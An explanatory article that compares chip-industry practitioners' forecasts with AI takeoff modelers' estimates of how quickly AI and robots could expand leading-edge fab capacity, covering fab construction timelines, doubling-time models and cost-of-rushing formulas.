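# Could AI and robots build chip factories in months? Where chip engineers and AI takeoff modelers disagree

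## What has to happen before a new chip factory produces in volume?

A fab, or fabrication plant, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Leading-edge fabs, which use the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production, make the processors that train and run AI systems. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

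How fast the world can build fabs matters to AI forecasts because more chips allow more AI, and more capable AI might help people make more chips. If this feedback loop is fast, growth in chip production could drive explosive growth in AI. But if each cycle takes five years, a sudden jump in AI would have to come mostly from better software running on existing chips.

Takeoff modelers are researchers who estimate how fast AI capability and the economy would grow once AI can do most work. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think advanced AI and robots could double the size of industry, including chip factories (fabs), in about a year at first and much faster later. Practitioners, the people who build, equip, run or manage fabs, mostly expect a pace close to today's.

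Some people don't fit neatly among either the chip engineers or the takeoff modelers. Elon Musk plans a chip complex in Texas, the Terafab, and has said "we will build and run the fab", though he has never run a leading-edge one. TSMC is discussing a part in the project and insists on running any Texas plant of its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, depends on fabs for his company's computing power and predicts that robots will build them. The physicist Richard Jones, who belongs to neither group, quotes that prediction without much sympathy in Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*. A working fab engineer wrote *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a guide to data and automation in fabs, for LessWrong, a forum where takeoff modelers debate.

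### Wafers, steps and yield

Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers. Modern fabs use wafers 12 inches across, build many chips side by side on each one, and commonly move the wafers in lots of 25. A process step is a single operation on the wafer, such as growing a film of oxide, etching part of it away or cleaning off the residue. Each wafer goes through hundreds of these steps, each done on a specialized machine called a tool.

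Some steps print the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells, for hundreds of millions of dollars each.

Cycle time is how long one wafer takes to pass through every step, which is months for leading-edge chips. Part of that time is processing and part is waiting. In the fab engineer's example, a suspicious thickness reading delays a batch of wafers for about two hours if the system remeasures automatically, and four if a person has to.

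Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. TSMC plans to put its A14 process into volume production in 2028, but it was already measuring yield by July 2026, when it reported a yield close to 90% on a 256-megabit test memory during its Q2 earnings call. A test memory is a small, regular structure, so this figure can't be used to predict the yield of a large AI processor.

Fabs raise yield through learning cycles. An engineer proposes a change to a step and gets approval to test it on experimental wafers. The fab splits a lot into groups, runs one group through the step at the old settings for comparison and the others under different conditions, then recombines the lot. Electrical tests near the end of the line show whether the change helped. If it did, the engineer asks to apply it to every wafer. According to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, whose author does not work at an advanced fab,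 practically all changes are approved this way. Analyzing the results may take only an afternoon, but the wafers first have to go through all the steps between the change and the test.

### From decision to volume output

Chipmakers seldom publish stage-by-stage timetables. The best regional figures come from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs in 30 years. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* lists them in a table. SupplyICs' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* gives a finer breakdown, but it is a parts distributor's blog post and a weak source. Its numbers are trustworthy only as far as they match real projects.

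| Stage | Typical duration | Source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 6–13 months in Taiwan, 14–20 in the US | Tom's Hardware | Construction starts before design ends |
| Building shell and utilities | 12–18 months | SupplyICs | The company orders tools meanwhile |
| Cleanroom | 9–12 months | SupplyICs | Tool orders continue |
| Tool installation and qualification | 12–15 months | SupplyICs | Early tools run test wafers while others arrive |
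| Ramp | 6–12 months | SupplyICs | More tools arrive as output climbs |

The last four rows add up to 39 to 57 months if nothing overlaps. Exyte's totals are much shorter, 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the US, partly because they stop earlier. The 38 months run from permitting and design until the plant can start wafer production, according to Semiconductor Digest's report on a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz. That excludes the ramp, in which a fab raises output and yield to the planned level. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that building a fab takes two to three years and the ramp another one to two.

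Blaschitz says Taiwan builds chip factories faster than the US for reasons that have little to do with physics: it issues permits faster, its crews work around the clock, and its builders have more practice. A Taiwanese construction drawing contains half the detail of a Western one because the builders already know the rest.

Blaschitz estimated that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work, or roughly 15,000 to 20,000 person-years. The cleanroom at its center, a hall of filtered air, may cover 40,000 square meters and hold 2,000 tools. Each tool needs about 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and other utilities, so a plant of that size has about 100,000 connections. Contractors shorten this work by preparing racks of pipe off site, according to JE Dunn's *Closing the Loop*, a builder's guide. They must still qualify the connection points (test them against the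 fab's specification) before anyone installs a tool.

Most of the money for a new fab goes to tools. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the structure accounts for only $4–6 billion. A chipmaker therefore has to start buying tools before the building is finished, and TSMC said in July 2026 that it works with its tool suppliers "well in advance". During the ramp, the fab team has to buy, receive, install and qualify hundreds of tools at the same time. Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act* tries to solve this problem. To qualify a furnace, for instance, engineers run test wafers through it and check that it grows a film of the right thickness without contaminating the wafers with particles or metal.

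Once enough tools pass, the fab runs engineering wafers, which serve to prove the process. Volume production for customers follows.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona went through these stages in public. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that construction had started and production would begin in 2026. It later delayed production to 2028. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 in January 2026 because American customers had pressed for more supply. The building was complete by TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call in April. According to UDN's *整理包* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the October call, the company was moving in and installing tools that month, and Wei expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. If that date holds, the project will have taken a little under five years from announcement to volume production.

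The first Arizona fab took about as long. TSMC announced it in May 2020, according to its history of the site, and broke ground in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet on SemiWiki. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) quotes Wei telling investors that the fab began producing engineering wafers in April 2024. Volume production began in early 2025, roughly a year late, and a Stanford case study, *Epilogue* (2026), attributes part of the delay to a shortage of workers. Yield was not the problem, since Fortune reported it as higher than in Taiwan and the case study puts it at about the same level.

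These dates are consistent with SupplyICs' later stages but don't confirm them. The second fab's building was finished by April 2026, so volume production will start at least 15 months after the building was finished. The first fab went from engineering wafers to volume production in less than a year.

Demand as well as engineering moved the second fab's date, so five years can't be taken as a physical minimum. When asked in July about the schedule for TSMC's newest Arizona investment, Wei said it would "depend on the market situation". Announcements can also make a project look faster than it was. In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later. The lead time, which runs from the decision to build until the fab produces in volume, may be longer, since a company can prepare land, buildings and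 tool orders before it announces a plant.

Both Arizona fabs also had a head start because they use processes that TSMC had already brought into production in Taiwan. The second fab's 3-nanometer process had been in volume production there since late 2022. For a new generation of chips, the chipmaker has to develop the manufacturing process as well as build the plant. In July 2026, TSMC estimated that development, construction and ramp-up together take five to seven years. Much of the development can happen during construction, but robots that put up buildings in half the time would still help a copy of an existing fab more than the first fab of a new generation.

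### What machines already do, and what people do

Altman imagines humanoid robots operating the whole supply chain, including factories, and then building more chip fabs. As Jones points out, humanoid robots are a poor fit for operating the inside of a fab. Wafers already go through hundreds of steps without anyone touching them, and the robots that carry them run on wheels.

Software also handles dispatching. When a lot is ready for its next step, the fab's control system finds a free tool, checks that its settings and recent test results are in order, sends the lot there and starts the correct recipe. At some steps it adjusts the recipe based on measurements from the previous step. Fabs have good reason to keep people away from this work because, according to MKS's *Semiconductor Process Automation*, an equipment maker's reference page, the staff who still have to enter the cleanroom are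 now the main source of stray particles in its air. According to the same page, wafer processing is fully automatic in modern 12-inch fabs, while in older 6- and 8-inch fabs each tool ran automatically but nothing coordinated them.

The term "fully automatic" describes less automation than it suggests. Applied Materials' *Nanochip Fab Solutions* uses a five-level scale of automation, on which automatic wafer transport belongs to level 1 and many fabs were only moving to level 3 in January 2020. Fabs may have advanced in the more than six years since then. Applied Materials also sells equipment to fabs, so it has an interest in describing their automation as incomplete.

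The work left for people is mostly repair, engineering and construction. In a typical maintenance entry in *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a technician opens a machine to find out why a lift keeps failing, finds one part that sticks at the end of its travel, replaces it and its two neighbors while the machine is open, and writes down the next steps. Engineers look for the causes of bad measurements and design the experiments that make up learning cycles. TSMC employs 84,000 people, and Jones notes that more than 80% of them are graduates and more than half hold a master's degree, which suggests that most of them are not manual laborers. Construction requires a different workforce. More than 10,000 workers had helped to build the Arizona site by the end of 2022, and Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives a figure of 6,000 for a typical fab with 1,200 tools.

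So a robot that could only move wafers would add almost nothing. One that could weld pipe, pull cable and repair a vacuum chamber would help much more. Software alone might also help much more if it could take over diagnosis from the engineers.

### Lead time, capacity growth and doubling time

People arguing about fabs and takeoff often mix up three quantities: the lead time of a single fab (a little under five years in Arizona), the yearly growth of the world's chip capacity, and the doubling time of something much broader, such as all robots or all industry.

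A long lead time does not by itself mean slow growth. If an industry opens one fab this year, two next year and four the year after, its capacity roughly doubles every year. This is true even if each fab takes five years, as long as companies start enough of them five years ahead. TSMC expects its yearly capacity for the 2-nanometer family to more than double in 2027, although it does not claim to build a fab in a year. That process only entered volume production at the end of 2025, so it is growing from a small base. Capacity can also grow without new fabs. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work and getting more wafers out of its existing plants.

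The lead time determines how long it takes for better AI to increase output through new fabs. A better AI that arrives today can improve existing fabs quickly, but it cannot get output from new ones until they are built. For the feedback loop between chips and AI, that delay may matter more than the growth rate before it.

If capacity grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 7% growth a year, it doubles in about ten years, and at 14% in a little over five. Doubling in one year takes 100% growth. Raising growth from 14% to 18% only shortens the doubling time to a little over four years.

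The doubling time of robots, or of industry as a whole, depends even less on how long a fab takes to build. Much simpler factories can make motors, gears and steel frames, so the number of robots could double every year for some time while leading-edge chip capacity did not, at least until the robots needed more chips than the fabs could supply. Altman goes from a first million robots to more chip fabs in a single sentence of his prediction, without saying there how long that would take.

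## What do takeoff modelers claim about the speed of chip production?

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman gives no timetable for his robot-built fabs and doesn't say how fast the number of robots would double. He concludes only that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Jones, at Soft Machines, suspects the passage may only mean that automation makes capital goods cheaper, a claim he accepts but doesn't consider new.

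When takeoff modelers discuss fabs specifically, they mostly talk about years, not months. Their estimates of a year or less are for robots or for industry as a whole.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that developers use to train the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs.

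Each loop has a delay. Training a new state-of-the-art AI takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to make enough of the new chips to match the number of existing chips. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. Revenue is a loose proxy for the number of chips made, since it also rises when prices do. The chip production loop has the longest delay because it requires new fabs, which take "years to build".

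They also expect AI to automate chip production last, after software and chip research. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists pass their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production also requires a very wide range of physical tasks, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

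Even the delay for chip technology may be too short. In the forum thread *three types of intelligence explosion*, a commenter pointed out that improvements at ASML presumably take longer than months, since they often require new fabs. The reply on behalf of the paper was "Agreed!" A better chip design can use an existing fab, but a better lithography machine has to be designed, built and installed before it can be used. So part of what the paper calls chip technology has delays closer to those of chip production.

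The same commenter thought that an explosion involving all three loops might look more like AI labor enlarging the whole economy than like a targeted effort to automate chipmaking, but that the targeted effort would probably still provide most of the acceleration. The reply agreed with the substance of this too.

Davidson and colleagues are much more confident that chip production would keep accelerating than they are about how fast it would be, though readers can easily confuse the two claims. They give the software loop alone about a 50% chance of continuing to accelerate, the chip technology loop alone about 65%, and the chip production loop alone, the slowest of the three, about 80%.

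"Accelerate" here means that each step of progress takes less time than the one before. This happens when doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. Doubling research effort may not double progress, because ideas get harder to find. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as much if there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. A loop that takes ten years the first time and nine the second is accelerating, so the 80% figure doesn't indicate whether the first robot-built fab would take five years or five months. It also leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

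These researchers also expect most of the gains to come from better software and chip technology rather than new fabs. They estimate that software could multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 10 trillion before it reaches physical limits. Better chip technology could add a factor of about a million, and more chip production on Earth a factor of about 100,000. All three estimates are very speculative, but someone who accepts them can expect a fast takeoff even if fabs still take a long time to build.

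*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), co-written by Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, focuses on software rather than hardware. It does so because developers can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements "typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles", a point most fab engineers would probably accept.

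### Where the figure of one year comes from

The best-known estimate of how fast robots could multiply is in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, the research group that also published the work on the three loops. Forethought calls it a rough research note and is "less confident in its methods and conclusions" than usual. The note estimates in two ways how quickly robots and other machines could double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies, but the machines were no better than today's.

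In one estimate, Forethought compares the value of factories with the value they produce each year. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock of factories can double in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since TSMC alone had revenue of $90 billion in 2024, but the error doesn't affect the ratio.) Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years.

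Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time, but Forethought considers this a small factor because determined builders have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. The ratio also leaves out human labor, which makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, but Forethought expects running factories day and night to more than make up for that. Finally, very capable AI managers might get two to four times as much out of the same machines. Together, these adjustments bring the doubling time down to "roughly 1 year or less".

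The other estimate is based on a single robot. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock could work three times as many hours, and under expert AI control it might do twice as much per hour as the average worker, so its work could be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought does not believe the five-month doubling time for robots. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, manufacturers have to recover the cost of a new factory in one year instead of ten, so the factory's share of each robot's cost goes up tenfold. Doubling the robots in five months would also mean building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which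 Forethought describes as a 50-fold speed-up. It expects "very large cost penalties" for building that fast and doubts that it is possible without significant technological progress.

According to Forethought, both problems mostly go away at a doubling time of around two years. It says a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in five months. The correct ratio is 4.8, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the difference. Forethought then cuts the estimate further by assuming that human thinking accounts for half the cost of making a robot and that AI would do that part almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though Forethought has less confidence in this method than in the one based on factories.

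Both methods start at a doubling time of about two years and get to one year by assuming that AI makes production much more efficient. That may well be true of AI capable enough to run an economy, but the data on factories don't show it. Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

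MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) come closest to claiming a timescale of months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that industrial output "could double every few years or even months", and they explain the basis for both ends of that range in a footnote.

The "few years" figure is based on construction times. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories, such as electric car plants, at one to three years, excluding permits. Their fastest case is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took ten months. In their example, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories are used for this. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

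The "months" figure comes from a calculation that leaves out factory construction time. A robot that costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and replaces $250,000 of labor a year, would pay for itself in under six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse present this as what would happen "if factory construction time is not a bottleneck". Practitioners and takeoff modelers disagree about whether it is one.

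None of these writers claims that anyone could build a leading-edge fab in months with today's manufacturing technology, though others in the field may have. Forethought, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, thinks industry could eventually double in days or weeks, but both base this on the growth rates of insects and other organisms, and on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Do estimates for industry apply to fabs?

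Forethought's ratio is an average over all US manufacturing, including bakeries and furniture makers. Applying the same method to a chipmaker would help check whether the ratio holds for chip production.

In 2024, TSMC had revenue of about $90 billion, net income of $37 billion and more than $23 billion of spending on new plants and equipment, according to figures Jones takes from its annual report. A company's value added is less than its revenue because it has to pay suppliers. If TSMC had spent $23 billion a year for only four years, its plants would have cost more than a full year's revenue. So the payback time is very probably more than a year before any gains from AI, though these figures can't show whether it is shorter or longer than the two years for manufacturing in general. TSMC's profits do look small next to its building costs, since leading-edge fabs cost more than $20 billion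 each and its entire 2024 net income would have paid for fewer than two.

A payback time shows how quickly a fab earns the money for another fab, but doesn't include the time it takes to build one. If the price of AI chips doubled tomorrow, TSMC's payback time would fall sharply, but nobody would be able to build a fab any faster.

A simple model relates the delay to the growth rate. Suppose that once running, a plant earns back its cost in *P* years, all its earnings go into new plants, and each new plant takes *L* years from payment to production. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = e^(−*gL*) / *P*, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*.

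| Payback time once running | No delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 weeks | 0.07 years | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The doubling times in the first column are a little shorter than Forethought's method would give because new plants start earning money for further plants right away. Halving the payback time halves the doubling time when there is no delay, but with a five-year delay like Arizona's, cutting the payback time from two years to one only shortens the doubling time from 3.6 years to 2.6. With that delay, the industry would take more than a year to double even if fabs paid for themselves in five weeks.

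This model underestimates how fast fab capacity can grow, for two reasons. Chipmakers pay for a fab in stages over several years instead of all at the start. They can also use outside money, which lets capacity grow faster than existing fabs could fund, as long as someone starts enough new fabs several years ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same for robots, with investors funding them heavily until the market is saturated. Growth is then limited by how fast people or robots can build, which a payback calculation doesn't measure.

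Other parts of the case for a one-year doubling time also don't apply well to fabs. Forethought argues that robot makers won't need new factories at first because they can take over existing ones. A car plant can probably switch to making robots, but it can't make leading-edge chips.

Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over. Output would about double from better workers, triple from better-run companies, and double again as office workers move to manual jobs. The tripling is based on the gap between top firms and average ones. Leading-edge chip production would probably gain less from closing that gap, because TSMC, the top firm, already does most of it. Extra manual workers could still help with the tens of millions of hours of construction work that a large fab takes.

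Takeoff modelers can point to Nvidia, whose AI chip revenue doubled about every year without anyone building a fab in a year, partly because fabs can make AI chips in place of other chips. In a rapid takeoff, AI chip companies could continue to grow this way for a while by outbidding phone and laptop makers for wafers. Once AI chips filled the leading-edge fabs, growth would depend on new fabs and on getting more out of each wafer.

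### The price of rushing

In most economic models, companies can build faster if they pay more. *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, built by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It assumes that the cost of adding computing hardware rises with the speed of the expansion, and that it rises much more steeply for AI hardware than for ordinary capital.

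Let *x* be the hardware that the world adds in a year as a fraction of what it already has, *a* the number of years over which expansion is normally comfortable, and *n* an exponent that sets how steeply costs rise. The cost per unit, relative to an unhurried build-out, is then

((1 + *ax*)^*n* − 1) / (*nax*).

Epoch AI sets *a* at two years, based on VerWey's data on past fab construction. It uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and 4 for AI hardware. It also assumes about 30% of the AI hardware fails or becomes obsolete every year, so some new chips only replace old ones. The table uses the two-year figure for both exponents to isolate the exponent's effect.

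| Hardware added per year, as a share of the stock | Resulting doubling time | Cost multiple with exponent 2 | Cost multiple with exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 years | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 | 10 |
| 200% | 5 months | 3 | 39 |

A one-year doubling would therefore cost ten times as much per unit of computing power as an unhurried expansion. The five-month doubling from Forethought's robot example would cost 39 times as much.

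A fast build-out could still happen. If AI workers were valuable enough, companies might pay ten times the price for the chips to run them, and the economy in a takeoff would also be growing quickly. But the speed of the build-out would depend on how much the extra chips are worth, which is separate from how fast robots can work.

Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgment, because AI chips depend on a complex supply chain that is hard to expand, and it gives 3 to 5 as a plausible range. The one-year doubling would be about 4 times as expensive as normal with an exponent of 3, and 24 times with an exponent of 5. No data exist for the most extreme speeds, because nobody has tried to double the world's computing hardware in five months.

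The formula may also overstate how quickly chip production can grow, because it treats all delay as an added cost. In *GATE*, enough money always buys more hardware right away, but a company that orders a fab today can't get wafers from it this year at any price. For the first few years of a takeoff, the wait for new fabs could limit production more than the added cost does.

### Why the time per loop matters

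In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out how such waiting times affect a feedback loop. He calls the time it takes to go around the loop once its generation time. His example is the howl of a microphone too close to its speaker. If they were 30 meters apart, the sound would get louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each increase has to travel back to the microphone before it can cause the next.

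Generation time, the length of one loop, is different from doubling time. If a loop takes *T* years and multiplies capacity by a factor *m*, the doubling time is *T* / log₂ *m*. For capacity to double every year, a five-year loop must multiply it by 32, and a two-year loop by 4.

For fabs, a factor of 32 would mean that the chips and AI from today's fabs help the world start building 32 times as much capacity, all of which opens five years later. Tool makers would have to expand on a similar scale. In *GATE*, this kind of expansion costs ten times the normal price. Shortening the loop makes the same doubling time much easier to reach, so a fab's lead time matters a great deal to takeoff modelers even though construction of different fabs can overlap.

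Forethought expects the number of robots to grow faster as robots get cheaper to make. It reasons that if the cost of making a robot halves, the number of robots will grow twice as fast. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, roughly what Forethought reports for the economy as a whole, and the first three take a year each. Industry then doubles every year for three years, every six months for the next year and a half, and every three months after that. By the end of year five, it has doubled eight times and grown to about 250 times its original size. A fab started on the first day and built on Arizona's timetable would only just be opening.

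Either robots learn to build fabs much faster, or industry manages with few extra chips for years, or a shortage of chips holds back everything that depends on them. Forethought mentions the last possibility in a caveat, which says that a type of physical capital could become a bottleneck if it improves more slowly than robots do and nothing can replace it. Fabs are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck.

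Ord also questions the assumption that fabs will get faster to build as they get cheaper. Halving the cost of a fab does not necessarily halve the time it takes to build one. He shows that if a loop can't get shorter than some minimum time and each round brings the same percentage improvement, growth stops accelerating and settles into a steady exponential, which may still be very fast but has a constant doubling time.

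Ord illustrates the opposite case with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In it, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are trying to double. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on. Their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord objects, among other things, that there are practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips. A new generation currently takes TSMC five to seven years, so even the two-year first doubling would need a large speed-up.

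The loops Ord lists take anywhere from seconds, for an AI rewriting the software around it, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks AI might shorten any of them by a substantial factor before reaching a minimum time, but he doesn't estimate that minimum for a fab.

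## What do people in the chip industry predict, and what kind of AI do they have in mind?

The most specific forecast from inside a fab comes from John Coleman, who works for Samsung at a US fab, developing AI models for manufacturing. On his LessWrong page, *John Coleman's Shortform*, he predicted, apparently in early 2026, that advanced AI would make chip capacity grow only slightly faster, even if capable humanoid robots arrived with it.

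### A Samsung engineer's forecast

Coleman asks what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) tomorrow. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of what people can do with their minds, but Coleman defines it as AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. He thinks this is plausible for near-term systems and notes that takeoff scenarios often include similar speeds as a first step.

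An AI like this could design a fab, order its tools and diagnose a bad batch of wafers, but it couldn't weld a pipe. Coleman separately assumes humanoid robots and includes them in his forecast for the next two to three years. The doubling times in the table follow from his growth rates.

| Capacity | Yearly growth without AGI | Yearly growth with AGI and robots | Doubling time without | Doubling time with |
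|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | 10.2 years | 8.0–8.6 years |
| Leading-edge chips | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 5.3 years | 4.1–4.5 years |

After three years, the world would have about 8–11% more leading-edge capacity than it would without AGI. Even Coleman's highest growth rate is less than a fifth of the rate implied by Forethought's one-year doubling time for industry.

Coleman is 70–80% confident in his analysis of which bottlenecks AI could relieve. He bases that analysis on more than three years of building AI for fabs. He is much less confident about what AGI could do. He says the 20–30% increase in growth rates "is ultimately a guess", and that he is probably wrong about specific timelines because companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

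His list of what AGI would and wouldn't speed up is more informative than the forecast itself.

| Part of the work | What AGI would speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Design, logistics and scheduling, saving 3–6 months | Concrete, steel and installation work, bad weather, steps that have to wait for earlier ones |
| Tools | Design and planning at ASML and its suppliers | Grinding optics, assembly and testing, with 12–18 months from order to delivery |
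| Yield | Finding the causes of defects and choosing better settings | Test runs of up to several months each, for 1–2 years at the leading edge |
| Technicians | Better and larger training programs | 8–10 weeks for entry-level courses, two years for a full qualification |

Coleman expects little from robots because purpose-built machines already do everything in a leading-edge fab except maintenance and repair. He thinks even perfectly reliable robots might raise production by less than 1%, through less scrap and better yield. Fabs would test robots for months before letting them do maintenance and repair, because a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses.

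### Where does the 20–30% come from?

Coleman doesn't calculate his forecast from the items on his list. He multiplies both the 7% and the 14% by 1.2 and 1.3, although the two kinds of capacity face different limits. For example, a shortage of EUV machines limits production of leading-edge chips but not of older kinds that don't need EUV. An estimate based on the bottlenecks would probably give a different increase for each kind of capacity.

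One item on the list can be roughly checked. If every new fab opened three to six months early and leading-edge capacity were growing by 14% a year, the world would have 3–7% more capacity at any given time. That is about half the extra capacity Coleman's forecast implies after three years, so the size of his guess is reasonable given his assumptions. But opening fabs early is a one-time gain, and capacity would then keep growing at 14% a year. It also requires tools to arrive earlier, which Coleman doubts will happen.

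The estimated saving of three to six months may be too low, at least for the US. If doing office work ten times as fast saves only that much of Exyte's 38 months, then office work takes up only 9–18% of the schedule. But Exyte allows 14–20 months for permits and design, which are mostly paperwork and engineering. AI could presumably do the design much faster, though officials would still have to read the applications, and some of the design happens during construction. Even without AGI, Taiwanese builders already finish much more than six months sooner than American ones.

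Coleman also writes that AGI might do engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster, which doesn't match the ten times in his definition, but the difference hardly affects his conclusion. If AI saves six months by doing office work ten times as fast, doing it 1,000 times as fast saves less than one more month, because almost all the remaining work is physical. The share of office work matters much more, as does whether AI can find ways to reduce the physical work needed.

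His forecast also leaves out much of what AI might do for yield, the part he knows best. Industry capacity figures normally count wafers, not working chips. If AI raised a struggling fab's yield from 70% to 85%, the fab would make 21% more working chips with no increase in capacity. That could matter more than Coleman's whole uplift when estimating how many AI chips the world can make. The gain would be smaller at fabs that already have high yields.

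The forecast is less relevant to takeoff than it looks because it covers such a short period. Most leading-edge fabs that will open in the next two to three years are already under construction, so even an extremely capable AI would have little time to add to them. A takeoff modeler could accept all of Coleman's numbers and still expect the growth rate to jump in year five. Coleman suggests that AI safety researchers might safely rule out chip production as a path to runaway AI progress, but his forecast doesn't support that conclusion. He does allow for a takeoff in under a year through better software.

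The largest gap in his argument concerns robots. He lists construction work and tool assembly among the constraints that would remain without humanoid robots, but he writes almost entirely about using robots inside a finished fab. The estimate of less than 1% doesn't cover robots that help build fabs or that assemble tools for ASML and its suppliers. His experience is good evidence about how fabs maintain their tools today, but much weaker evidence about future robots. He says his view that such robots are extremely unlikely within ten years comes largely from his robotics professor.

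### What would change Coleman's mind?

Coleman names five findings that would make him expect much faster growth:

- AI predicts yield accurately without running physical wafers.
- AI helps ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- AI finds a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- AI discovers a way of printing chips that doesn't need EUV and that manufacturers can scale up quickly.
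- Someone finds past cases in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals.

He sees no plausible route to any of these breakthroughs. He doubts the yield prediction because physicists can't fully simulate even waves on a beach. That comparison is weak, since engineers at a fab only need to know which settings produce working chips, and an approximate model might be enough for that.

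The ASML figure makes the best test because it is a number that outsiders can follow. Going from 65 machines a year to 200 in two years means growing by 75% a year, or doubling about every 15 months. This is close to the pace that Forethought expects for industry in general, so Coleman would change his mind at roughly the point where the modelers turned out to be right. (He also gives the 65 machines as a quarterly figure in places, which must be a slip. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 a year. Coleman says he relied heavily on an AI model for research and writing, though he reviewed every line.)

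Faster-curing concrete would be much weaker evidence. Curing often takes around a month and a fab project takes several years, so even eliminating the curing time would shorten the project only slightly. The past cases are the only item on the list that anyone could look for without waiting for better AI.

### AI as a better tool

Jones, at Soft Machines, gives no growth rates but contrasts Altman's prediction with what he sees happening in factories now. Machine learning, combined with physics-based simulations, helps tune individual tools, such as the machines that implant ions in a wafer. A manufacturer can then combine its models of all these tools into a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the whole production process, and use it to improve that process. Jones expects language models to help companies manage what they know, although much of the knowledge needed to build a fab isn't on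 the internet.

Jones's essay describes AI in current manufacturing well, but it combines the question of whether robots should look like people with the separate question of how capable AI will be. Jones gives good reasons why robots mostly shouldn't look like people. But Forethought's estimates cover robots and other machines of any shape, and an AI that could do the work of TSMC's engineers would be just as useful to a takeoff if it didn't have a humanlike body. Jones's essay is also weaker evidence than Coleman's experience on the details of running a fab.

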